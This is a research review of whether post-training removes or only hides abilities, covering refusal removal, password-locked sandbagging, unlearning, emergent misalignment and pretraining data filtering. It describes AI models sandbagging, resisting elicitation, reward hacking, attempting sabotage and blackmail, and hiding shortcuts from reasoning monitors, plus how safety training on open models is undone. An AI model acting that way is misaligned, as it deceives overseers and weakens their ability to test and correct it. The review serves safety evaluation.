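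They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning, then trained later checkpoints on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier checkpoints on the outputs of later ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721. However, the two directions used different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict. In the second test, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training were safer at first but less safe after the unsafe examples. The early drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

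This shows that extra safety training of the same kind needn't make a model harder to corrupt. It is weaker evidence that models are pulled back toward their pretrained behavior, since the unsafe examples pushed the model in the same direction. When the fine-tuning data was harmless, extra safety training did help Llama. Guo and colleagues trained the model on refusal examples and then on 100 harmless ones. It gave harmful answers 85.7 percent of the time if it had started with 256 refusal examples, but 59.6 percent of the time if it had started with 10,000. In Qwen the difference was only 5 points.

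### When refusals return but the edit stays

Undoing a behaviour doesn't require undoing the change that caused it. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five chat models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to suppress refusal. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which only about 0.1 percent of responses were refusals. On average, the models refused 90 percent of harmful requests before the edit, 6 percent after it and 61 percent after fine-tuning.

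To see whether fine-tuning had reversed the edit, they calculated

reversal = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where E is the edit, U is the change made by fine-tuning, and ⟨U, E⟩ measures how far the two point the same way. A value of 1 would mean that fine-tuning had cancelled the edit exactly. The largest value in any of their 20 runs was 0.0079, or 0.79 percent, and the average was 0.09 percent. The models had started to refuse again with the edit almost untouched.

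Glass and colleagues suggest that the models found another route to refusal, but they didn't trace it, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning created that route or strengthened an existing one. Refusal rates recovered to between 45 and 86 percent, depending on the model. After reinforcement learning (RL) with human-feedback data and a reward model, the average stayed at 7 percent. The two runs used different data, so this doesn't show that RL preserves such edits better than supervised fine-tuning does.

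Anyone who checks a model by looking for a known edit in its weights could therefore be badly misled. The behaviour needs testing again after every round of training.

In the control runs, models without the edit refused 90 percent of harmful requests before the same fine-tuning and 94 percent after it. Developers may be able to prevent the drift that Guo and colleagues saw by including a very small share of refusals in the fine-tuning data, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

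### Does regulation make safety training reversible?

A simple argument based on these results is that safety training is easy to undo because it leaves a model's abilities in the weights and affects only when the model uses them, which is a kind of change that is easy to reverse.

The claim about regulation is well supported for refusals in chat models. One direction has a large effect on these refusals, and a base model gives mostly safe responses if someone else writes the first few words. The claim is less well supported for models that reason about a request before answering. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models Yamaguchi and colleagues studied, to recall safety policies and apply them in its chain of thought, which looks more like composition than regulation.

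Dangerous abilities plausibly remain after safety training, but high rates of harmful answers are weaker evidence of this than they seem. These rates measure how often a model complies, and a compliant answer about a laboratory procedure can still be wrong. Removing refusals from a chat model by editing one direction seems to reduce its general ability only slightly, but Llama lost a good deal of ability in Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning. A proper test would compare a model's accuracy on dangerous tasks after its refusals are removed with that of a version that never had safety training.

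The weakest step in the argument is the inference that if training changes only when a model uses its abilities, the change is easy to reverse. Such a change could be hard to reverse if training had spread it across the network, as DPO does when it reduces toxicity, and had tested it in many situations. But safety training is often short and narrow. Even Guo and colleagues' larger refusal set contained only one kind of example, a harmful request followed by an explicit refusal.

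The fact that a change is easily undone also doesn't show that it affected only when a model uses its abilities, because further training can damage newly acquired knowledge too. In one of Guo and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuning raised Qwen's score on questions about news articles from 32.1 to 39.4, and training on 100 unrelated examples then lowered it to 37.9, a loss of about a fifth of the gain. The same kind of training raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to around 70 percent, so the refusals were clearly more fragile in practice. But a refusal can depend on which of two almost equally likely opening words the model produces, so a small change can flip the whole response, while a score averaged over many facts falls gradually. The difference in fragility may therefore be due as much to the tests as to whether training changed the model's abilities or only when it uses them.

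A control model that never learned the behaviour, as in Jain and colleagues' experiments, would give a clearer answer.

Easy reversal also helps developers repair a model. Ten examples were enough to restore the refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data had broken, and a few examples may also undo other bad training, such as narrow fine-tuning that makes a model misbehave broadly. If nobody could undo a model's safety training, nobody could correct the mistakes in it either, such as teaching the model to refuse reasonable requests.

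### Who can change the weights

How much fragility matters depends on who does the later training. A company that adapts a model for its own product doesn't want to make it unsafe, so the main danger is that it never checks whether it has. The company can test the model afterward, add some refusals to its training data, or use a gentler method such as LoRA.

Someone who tampers with an open model can choose the data, try many times and keep the version that works. Arditi and colleagues' edit needed no training. For open models, refusal training mainly deters casual misuse. A stronger safeguard would have to make restoring an ability take about as much work as teaching it. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining is one attempt at this.

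Users of a closed model can't edit its weights, but they can write prompts designed to get past the first few words of a refusal. Some developers have also let users write the start of the response, as Anthropic did in 2024. Some sell fine-tuning as a service, where the developer can screen the data and test the result before anyone uses the model. The developer's own later training is also a risk, and Yan and colleagues' results suggest that companies should retest refusals if they add mathematics training after safety training.

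### Attempts at more durable training

One approach is to extend safety training beyond the first words of a response. Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made the model differ from the base model further into its responses and often made it more resistant to common jailbreaks. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains a model to reason about safety, and reports that its responses to unsafe requests differ greatly from the base model's throughout, while its responses to ordinary requests change little. *ShallowDefend* (2026) accepts that the model decides early whether to refuse, but has it write an explicit assessment of the request before answering.

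These methods should help against prompts that get past the first words of a refusal. But a large difference from the base model doesn't show that the change would survive further fine-tuning, and an explicit assessment is also a behaviour that later training could weaken.

Other methods protect refusals during fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues limited how far the probabilities of the first few tokens could move, which reduced the damage from harmful data. *RefusalGuard* preserves the activation patterns that support refusal, and it kept models much safer than plain LoRA did while they learned grade-school mathematics. Guo and colleagues found that LoRA and ASAM also helped, but less as the training data grew. All of these methods work only if whoever does the fine-tuning chooses to use them, so they can prevent accidental drift but can't stop someone who wants to remove an open model's safeguards.

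*Safety for Whom?* (2026) notes that training a reasoning model on short, standard refusals can restore its safety but may remove a substantial part of its reasoning ability. A test of durable safety training therefore has to measure what the model can still do, as well as what it refuses after further training.

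## Abilities and tendencies that remain after training hides them

When a model stops showing an ability, training may have removed the ability or only stopped the model from using it. Researchers usually check by training the model a little more and seeing whether the ability returns. Skills that experimenters hid tend to return quickly, and so does most of the pretrained knowledge that researchers have tried to erase. A quick return doesn't by itself prove that the ability was still there, because some abilities are quick to learn from scratch.

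### Latency as a matter of degree

A fair test compares the cost of restoring an ability with the cost of teaching it to a similar model that never had it:

r = C_restore / C_teach,

where each cost is the number of training examples or steps that the model needs to reach the same score. If r is close to 0, nearly all of the ability was still in the weights. If r is close to 1, little of use was left. Values in between mean that part of the ability survived.

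Suppose that after safety training a model fails questions about a certain toxin, and retraining on 200 examples brings its score back to 70 percent. If a model that never had the knowledge needs 20,000 examples to reach 70 percent, r is 200/20,000, or 0.01, and the safety training only hid the knowledge. If that model needs 250, r is 0.8, and the 200 examples probably taught the first model most of what it now knows. A tester who retrains only the first model can't tell these cases apart. In Jain and colleagues' toy models, where fine-tuning often put a thin wrapper around an old skill, r ranged from about 0.02 to 0.67.

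The ratio depends on the target score and on the control. If the control knows no chemistry, almost any knowledge of toxins will look latent, so the control should differ from the tested model only in the ability under test. For a large model, making such a control may require a second pretraining run without the relevant text, which few teams can afford. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call the lack of a reliable baseline the main problem with tests based on relearning speed.

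*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses a narrower definition. A model "exhibits" a capability if it does the task well when asked, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt that contains a French dictionary isn't a reasonable way to test whether a model can translate French, because the prompt supplies the ability. This definition suits models that people can only prompt. It excludes abilities that only further training brings out, which matter whenever someone else can change the weights.

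### Skills behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning would expose a model's hidden skill. They first fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Because the password still worked, they knew the models had the skill. They then tried to bring it out without the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one correct demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so this is clear evidence of a latent ability even without a control. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter and carries little information. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and training on one kind of task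 often restored performance on a different kind, even when each had its own password.

Results were worse without good demonstrations. Locked models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than it did, but often stayed well below their hidden level. RL recovered most of the programming skill, but it struggled with mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak model that rarely got anything right, because there were too few successes to reward, as in the toy experiments on composition.

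A lock added by fine-tuning may be easier to break than one that arises in other ways. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained 18-million-parameter networks with the lock from the start. Unlocking them took two to four times as much data, but still only a small amount.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) took eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and changed their activations along a single direction to match an honest reference. (Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test.) The change closed 94 to 101 percent of the gap between locked and honest performance. Accuracy stayed low until the activation got close to the honest value, then rose. A tester whose steering vector is slightly too weak would therefore see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that the model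 lacks the skill.

The direction also depends little on which subject is hidden. A direction fitted on grade-school science questions brought out hazardous knowledge too, as one would expect if the lock controls effort in general and leaves the knowledge intact. However, prompting, fine-tuning and RL each produced sandbagging along a different direction, so a tester who doesn't know how the sandbagging arose may search along the wrong one.

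### A lock that resists training

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a change in when a model uses an ability isn't always easy to reverse, a question the earlier evidence on safety training left open. They trained versions of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to find security flaws in code but not report the ones a weaker model would miss. Then they fine-tuned each version for 64 steps on ordinary chat responses. The table gives the percentage of hard-to-find flaws that each version reported.

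| Version | Before the chat training | After the chat training |
|---|---|---|
| Never locked | 71.2 | 32.0 |
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 31.4 |
| Trained to resist elicitation | 0.0 | 3.3 |

The chat training cut even the never-locked version to 32 percent, so it removed practically the whole lock and made both versions worse at the task. Without the never-locked version for comparison, a tester would have seen the password-locked version appear to recover less than half of its skill and wrongly blamed the lock for the rest.

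The third version had been trained against simulated attempts to retrain it. It reported at most 14 percent of the hard flaws through 384 steps of chat training, reached 40 percent at 512, and became incoherent after that. Yet in its private reasoning, it identified the flaws about as often as the original model did, so it still had and used the ability, and only its reporting had changed. Its resistance was also narrow, since training on a weaker model's answers to the same kind of question broke it soon after two steps.

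### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is training that tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. Deeb and Roger define success strictly. Take a question whose answer can't be guessed, such as whether an organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the model's weights would look no different had the answer been the other year. In symbols,

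I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ stands for the original weights, U(θ) for the weights after unlearning, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the researchers used a test that doesn't require a model that never knew the facts. They applied unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, mainly in Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and asked it about the rest. Retraining on some of the facts doesn't teach the model the others. For example, the years of some events don't reveal the years of others. If the model gets the remaining facts right, it must have kept them, and retraining only led it to use them again.

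Three unlearning methods all failed this test on knowledge from pretraining, including dates of twentieth-century events and hazardous information from biology, chemistry and computer security. After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the original model's score after the same retraining. Accuracy on the dates recovered even when the unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's other knowledge.

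Most of the knowledge survived, but the 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much, because guessing gets a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scores 60 percent, a model that keeps 88 percent of that score gets 52.8 percent, and keeps 79 percent of the original's advantage over guessing.

Less knowledge could be recovered when it came from fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then applied the same methods. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was under 35 percent. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2 percent after the same retraining, close to chance. If the original model scored around 90 percent, a recovery rate of 35 percent is about what a model with no knowledge would get, so these two methods may have removed the facts rather than hidden them. Deeb and Roger suspect that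 fine-tuning stores facts in a shallower way that is easier to reverse. This was only one dataset, but it suggests that testing unlearning methods on freshly taught facts makes the methods look better than they are.

The test could also have missed facts that unlearning had hidden one by one. To check, Deeb and Roger taught the model birth years while training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while training only the second half, so the facts stored in the first half had to still be there. Accuracy on the unlearned facts fell to 35 percent, and retraining on other hidden facts quickly brought it back to 83 percent.

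Unrelated training can undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how unlearned models tend to recover erased content when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain it, whereas a model retrained without that content ideally would not. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines networks simple enough to interpret in full and reports that almost all of the change from later fine-tuning went toward reversing the changes made by the erasure. In chat models, by contrast, Glass and colleagues found that refusals returned even though the edit that had suppressed them stayed in the weights.

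### Evidence of real loss

Post-training can also make models fail questions they used to answer correctly. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models, question by question, before and after a stage of training. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that scores 70 percent both before and after may now fail 15 percent of the questions that it used to get right and answer a different 15 percent correctly for the first time.

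Some of those losses are lucky guesses that didn't repeat. Harmon and colleagues therefore subtract

F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) · (1 − a_after),

where a is accuracy and k is the number of options. In the example, with four options, this is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent, which leaves 12 percent as forgetting. The correction is probably too small. It assumes that guesses before and after training are unrelated, but a model is likely to be ignorant of many of the same questions both times. If the 40 percent that it doesn't know are exactly the same ones, guessing alone produces losses of 7.5 percent.

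By this measure, forgetting was mostly low to moderate (below about 20 percent). It was worst for questions about culture and general knowledge, and larger models forgot less. Models often improved substantially in mathematics and logic after instruction tuning or reasoning training. Training on a narrow set of coding problems consistently caused high forgetting.

This is weaker evidence for the machinery account than it appears, because much of it may be failed elicitation, as Harmon and colleagues themselves say. When they read the coding models' answers, they found that some models refused to answer with a letter if the options contained numbers, or put the answer inside a Python program. One mathematics model sometimes drifted into random text in several languages. These models may have kept the knowledge but stopped following the question's format. The gains are also uncertain evidence,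 since many of them probably come from better use of old knowledge.

A small piece of theory shows how a behaviour can disappear completely without damage. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a model as a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one:

p(x) = (1 − β) · p_new(x) + β · p_old(x).

The model is then fine-tuned only on examples of the new behaviour. If the two behaviours never produce the same text, the loss is −ln(1 − β) plus a constant, where β is the old behaviour's share. This loss is lowest when β is 0, so training pushes β to zero even though the model could represent the old behaviour perfectly. In this idealized case, forgetting changes only how often the model uses the old behaviour, not its ability to produce it. Real networks share weights between behaviours, so the ability may also decay.

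Deeb and Roger's method could help show whether the model has really lost these facts. Researchers could retrain a model on half the questions it seems to have forgotten and test whether it can then answer the other half. Until someone does this at scale, the invented birth years are better evidence of real loss than the much larger survey, because the experimenters tried to recover the birth years and failed.

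### Emergent misalignment

Training can bring out hidden tendencies as well as hidden skills. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning on the code didn't have this effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

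Researchers at OpenAI followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used sparse autoencoders to compare the model before and after such training, and found that several features associated with badly behaved characters had become more active. A feature for a toxic character influenced the misbehaviour most. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples made the model behave well again. The misbehaviour also appeared in models without safety training, so safety training wearing off can't fully explain it.

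A regulatory account can explain this. The training examples contain no opinions about enslaving humans, so those opinions must come from what the model already knew. If post-training selects among characters from pretraining, as Marks and colleagues argue, each new example is evidence about which character is speaking. An assistant that secretly sabotages its user's code is probably hostile in other ways, while one that supplies the same code to a teacher probably isn't. This difference would explain the result with the security class.

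An autoencoder trained before the fine-tuning can describe later changes only in terms of features the model already had, so it would find old features at work even if fine-tuning had created new ones. The experiment that restored good behaviour with a few hundred examples also lacks a control. Zhou and colleagues made a base model respond safely most of the time with a small training set that was nearly all about other things. If good behaviour is that easy to teach, restoring it quickly doesn't show that the model had kept it.

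Ordinary generalization may explain some of these results without any stored character. In the forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks with minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28 to 78 percent. The tasks were all similar in structure, so the model may simply have learned how to cheat on that kind of task. It also cheated on some of the serious tasks before fine-tuning, so the result is at least partly an increase in an existing tendency.

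Traits can also come from the model that wrote the training examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised post-training and showed odd traits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. For some small sets of prompts, removing the examples from the training data didn't remove these traits, but having a different teacher model answer the same prompts did. Perhaps the remaining examples were enough to suggest the original teacher's character, and examples of another character were needed to outweigh them. Engels and Nanda list persona selection among seven possible explanations and don't know which features of the data are responsible.

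A tendency can also persist in some settings after it disappears from others. Hubinger and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic and Redwood Research, gave a pretrained model information about reward hacking (getting a reward without doing the task as intended). They then trained it with RL on coding tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage. Safety training with chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat-style tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. This result is similar to that of Jain and colleagues' jailbreak experiment, except that a tendency persisted rather than a skill.

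### Shortcuts that disappeared from the written reasoning

A case from Google shows how training can hide a tendency. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon about the effect of training directly on a model's written reasoning. To estimate this effect, Google examined an existing small run that was not part of any production model.

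During training, words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The fall in suspicious wording exaggerates how much less open the model became about its shortcuts. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 silently and 89 openly. If the total rose by 26 percent, it took 126 at the end, about 46 silently and 80 openly. Open shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, while silent ones roughly quadrupled. Someone who counted suspicious words would have thought the model was improving, even though it was taking more shortcuts.

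Google compared this with a similar run after it had hidden the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. This doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since training may have just discouraged sentences that mentioned hacking. Either way, a monitor that reads the reasoning has fewer mentions of the shortcuts to detect.

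### Testing what a model can do

An ordinary test measures only the abilities a model shows. A developer that wants to claim a model can't help with a dangerous task therefore has to try to bring the ability out, and the password experiments suggest trying fine-tuning on correct examples first. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as a strong approach and still the most widely used. At least one developer, Google, already treats what a model shows and what it can do as separate questions. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation, and the report's assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes a section on "Evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance".

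A failed attempt at elicitation sets only a lower limit on what the model can do. Fine-tuning works best with expert demonstrations, which nobody can write for a task the model does better than any human. RL doesn't need demonstrations, but it needs occasional successes and a reliable way to recognize them. Testers should therefore report how much effort they made and what data they used. They should also run the same procedure on a model known to have a similar hidden skill, because if it fails to reveal the skill there, finding nothing in another model is little evidence that the skill is absent.

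If the ability does appear, the tester still has to decide whether the fine-tuning revealed it or taught it. For someone deciding whether to release a model's weights, this may matter less than how much fine-tuning an attacker needs in total. If 200 examples are enough to make a model dangerous, an attacker won't care whether r is 0.01 or 0.8. The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Better unlearning or different pretraining data might help if the model already had the knowledge, but removing it from this model achieves little when any similar model can learn it from 200 examples.

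Testers should check for tendencies in the settings where they would do harm, since Hubinger and colleagues' model passed in chat and failed as an agent. They should also compare what a model does with what it writes about its actions, and be suspicious when only the writing improves. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a closed model are at a disadvantage because they can't fine-tune it or examine its internals. They can show that it has a dangerous ability if they happen to find the right prompt, but they can do little to show that it lacks one.

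## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Most of the pretrained knowledge that researchers have tried to make models unlearn came back with a little retraining, and refusal training is also easy to undo. If post-training only hides knowledge, the lasting solution is to never teach it to the model. Developers can try to do this by data filtering, or removing chosen material from the training text before training. Anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge then has to find the missing material and train the model on it, which should take more work than recovering knowledge already in the weights.

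Experiments on models with up to 7 billion parameters mostly support this reasoning. Filtered models usually withstand more tampering than models given safeguards after pretraining, but the difference varies widely between studies. Filtering works better for specific facts than for broad skills, and a filtered model can still use information in its prompt.

### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different versions of the same text. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialist material. They wanted to keep out biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons risks. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam, tests this knowledge.

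Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for key terms, which a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. The 91.58 percent of pretraining documents with fewer than two of these terms went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small text classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, classified the rest. Because the classifier processed less than a tenth of the documents, it used only about 0.83 percent as much computation as training the model.

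The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every document that the word list flagged. This removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the first phase of training and 9.36 percent from the second. A milder version used the classifier in the second phase, where it removed 4.96 percent. Both filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, with a little data repeated to replace what was removed.

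The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. But standard benchmarks are coarse, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may have effects these tests miss.

Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent, while random guessing would score 25, so the team used two stricter versions. One dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models scored below the unfiltered model on this version, but above models treated with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the activations produced by harmful text. The other version had the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models scored no better than chance. Before any tampering, then, filtering was only about as good as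 the best post-training safeguards.

### Resistance to further training

The advantage of filtering appeared when O'Brien and colleagues tried to undo each safeguard. They fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. Filtering held up throughout, while safeguards added after pretraining generally fail within a few hundred steps. The team reports a more than tenfold improvement over its post-training baselines.

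They also ran the same fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the biology exam didn't change. This is a more informative test of whether the knowledge was ever there, because general Wikipedia articles teach little specialist biology, so any rise in score after training on them must come mostly from knowledge the model already had. Circuit breaking had hidden that knowledge, which the filtered models mostly lacked.

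The attack was small in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU hour, and its 300 million tokens were about 0.06 percent of what the models saw in training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands, and they expect the main obstacle to be getting good data. The WMDP datasets and exams cost more than $200,000 to make. That figure includes writing exam questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, but truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble than this harmless stand-in. Nobody has measured how much dangerous material an attacker would need.

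O'Brien and colleagues hoped that teaching the models false information would protect them further. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 documents in two ways, one with errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice and one altered so heavily that it kept returning to high-school cell biology. They then mixed the false documents into the last phase of training. The models may have learned the real subject slightly more slowly afterward, but the false documents gave no convincing gain over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' exam scores. The team suspects that the biology-like text taught the models enough vocabulary to guess better. They also think the errors didn't form a consistent false account of the subject because Claude rewrote each document separately.

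Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to attacks on their activations. Filtering alone had been weaker against both.

These models were not instruction-tuned and were weaker than other open models of their size. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original exam. A more capable model might infer more of a missing subject from the rest of its training text.

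### When someone supplies the knowledge

A filtered model lacks certain facts but can still use them when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking did not do well even then, because the method interferes with processing the subject as well as recalling it. But fine-tuning a model and also giving it the abstract overcame every defence the team tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

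This is the main limit of data filtering, and it matters more now that many models search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is reasonable for a single fact that is easy to look up, but less reassuring if the difficult part is knowing what to search for or combining scattered sources, because filtering leaves those general skills in place.

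A filtered model's dependence on outside information can be useful to a company that runs the model on its own servers. The company can control which databases the model searches and give access only to users it trusts. The model may also have to do more of its reasoning in writing because it can't rely on recall, and a monitor could then examine that reasoning. The company has neither advantage when someone downloads the model and runs it privately.

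### Filtering single tokens

Filtering whole documents discards harmless text along with the dangerous parts. If an article about water-efficient farming mentions food poisoning once, the filter has to keep or discard the whole article. Keeping it may teach a model something dangerous, because models can learn from scattered fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases in documents that were otherwise in English.

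Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology. To label a sample of text, they used 600 medical features in a sparse autoencoder. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule covers phrases such as "insert the catheter", where only one word is medical on its own. They then trained a small classifier on these labels so they could process the full training text with little compute.

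They tried two versions. In the first, the model could read the medical tokens but was not trained to predict them. The second kept that change and also replaced the tokens with a blank marker, so the model never saw them. The second version removed more knowledge but left gaps in sentences.

The largest models tested had 1.8 billion parameters. With document filtering, training them took about 30 times the computation that an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well, and with token removal it took more than 7,000 times. Both ratios grew with model size.

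In compute-optimal training, the amount of data grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in compute therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with around 21 million parameters. The smallest model in the main experiments had 61 million, so the 7,000 figure seems to rely on extrapolating beyond the measured range. That makes the exact number less certain than the finding that token filtering works much better. The exam results also support that finding, since the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical questions and only slightly lower than before in biology.

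Token filtering was also harder to undo with fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford compared it with RMU, a widely used unlearning method that pushes a model's activations on the target subject toward a random direction. The largest token-removed model needed 13 times as much medical fine-tuning text as the RMU model to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Document filtering required only 1.5 times as much text as RMU, far below the tenfold gain in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

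A developer may also want the model to decline questions on the missing subject rather than invent answers. After the same refusal training, the token-removed model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though it knew little about medicine. It did not refuse noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model, however, refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-removed model only had to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this explanation, the filtered models had more trouble telling two medical specialities apart, so a developer couldn't easily teach such a model to refuse one missing subject and discuss another.

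### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

Filtering depends on correct labels, and nobody can label a web-sized dataset perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called selective gradient masking (SGTM), which lets the model train on the unwanted subject but steers what it learns into a small set of weights that are deleted afterward.

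They tested it by removing knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. They treated each article according to its label.

| Text | Intervention during training | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Cancel the updates to ordinary weights | Reserved only |
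| Labelled as another subject | Switch the reserved weights off | Ordinary only |
| Unlabelled | None | Both |

Most articles went into the unlabelled group, including 90 percent of those on other subjects. The training described in the second row teaches the model to work without its reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero once training ended.

The method tolerates missing labels because the separation reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights have become good at predicting biology, unlabelled biology text mostly changes those same weights. The team measured this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the aim was to remove Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, which came to 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that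 had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens:

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7 percent.

Leakage under ordinary filtering is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage under SGTM fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but even the largest of these is tiny by current standards.

In models trained on Wikipedia, SGTM removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same performance on other subjects, but it made training about 5 or 6 percent less efficient. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The unlearned model needed 13 million biology tokens, the SGTM model needed 92 million, and the two filtered models needed 85 million and 92 million.

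The filtered models can serve as the control that most unlearning studies lack. Restoring the unlearned model's biology knowledge took about 15% as much training as teaching that knowledge to a filtered model, so most of it was still there. Restoring it to the SGTM model took about as much training as teaching a filtered model, as one would expect if deleting the reserved weights had removed nearly all of it.

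### Training against a subject

Filtering leaves a model ignorant of a subject but does nothing to stop it from learning the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression during pretraining. They targeted medicine, as Rathi and Radford had, and removed the 20 percent of the text that was most medical. They then used the most medical quarter of the removed text, 5 percent of the original total, as examples of what not to learn.

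After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step in the opposite direction on this medical text. Leaving out the details of the optimizer, the two kinds of step are

ordinary: θ ← θ − η · ∇ℓ(kept text)

suppression: θ ← θ + cη · ∇ℓ(medical text),

where θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the prediction error, η is the learning rate and c sets the strength of suppression. The first step makes the kept text easier to predict, and the second makes the medical text harder to predict.

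The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on to predict such papers as well as a model pretrained on unfiltered data. In this study, the researchers applied RMU to a model pretrained on filtered data.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
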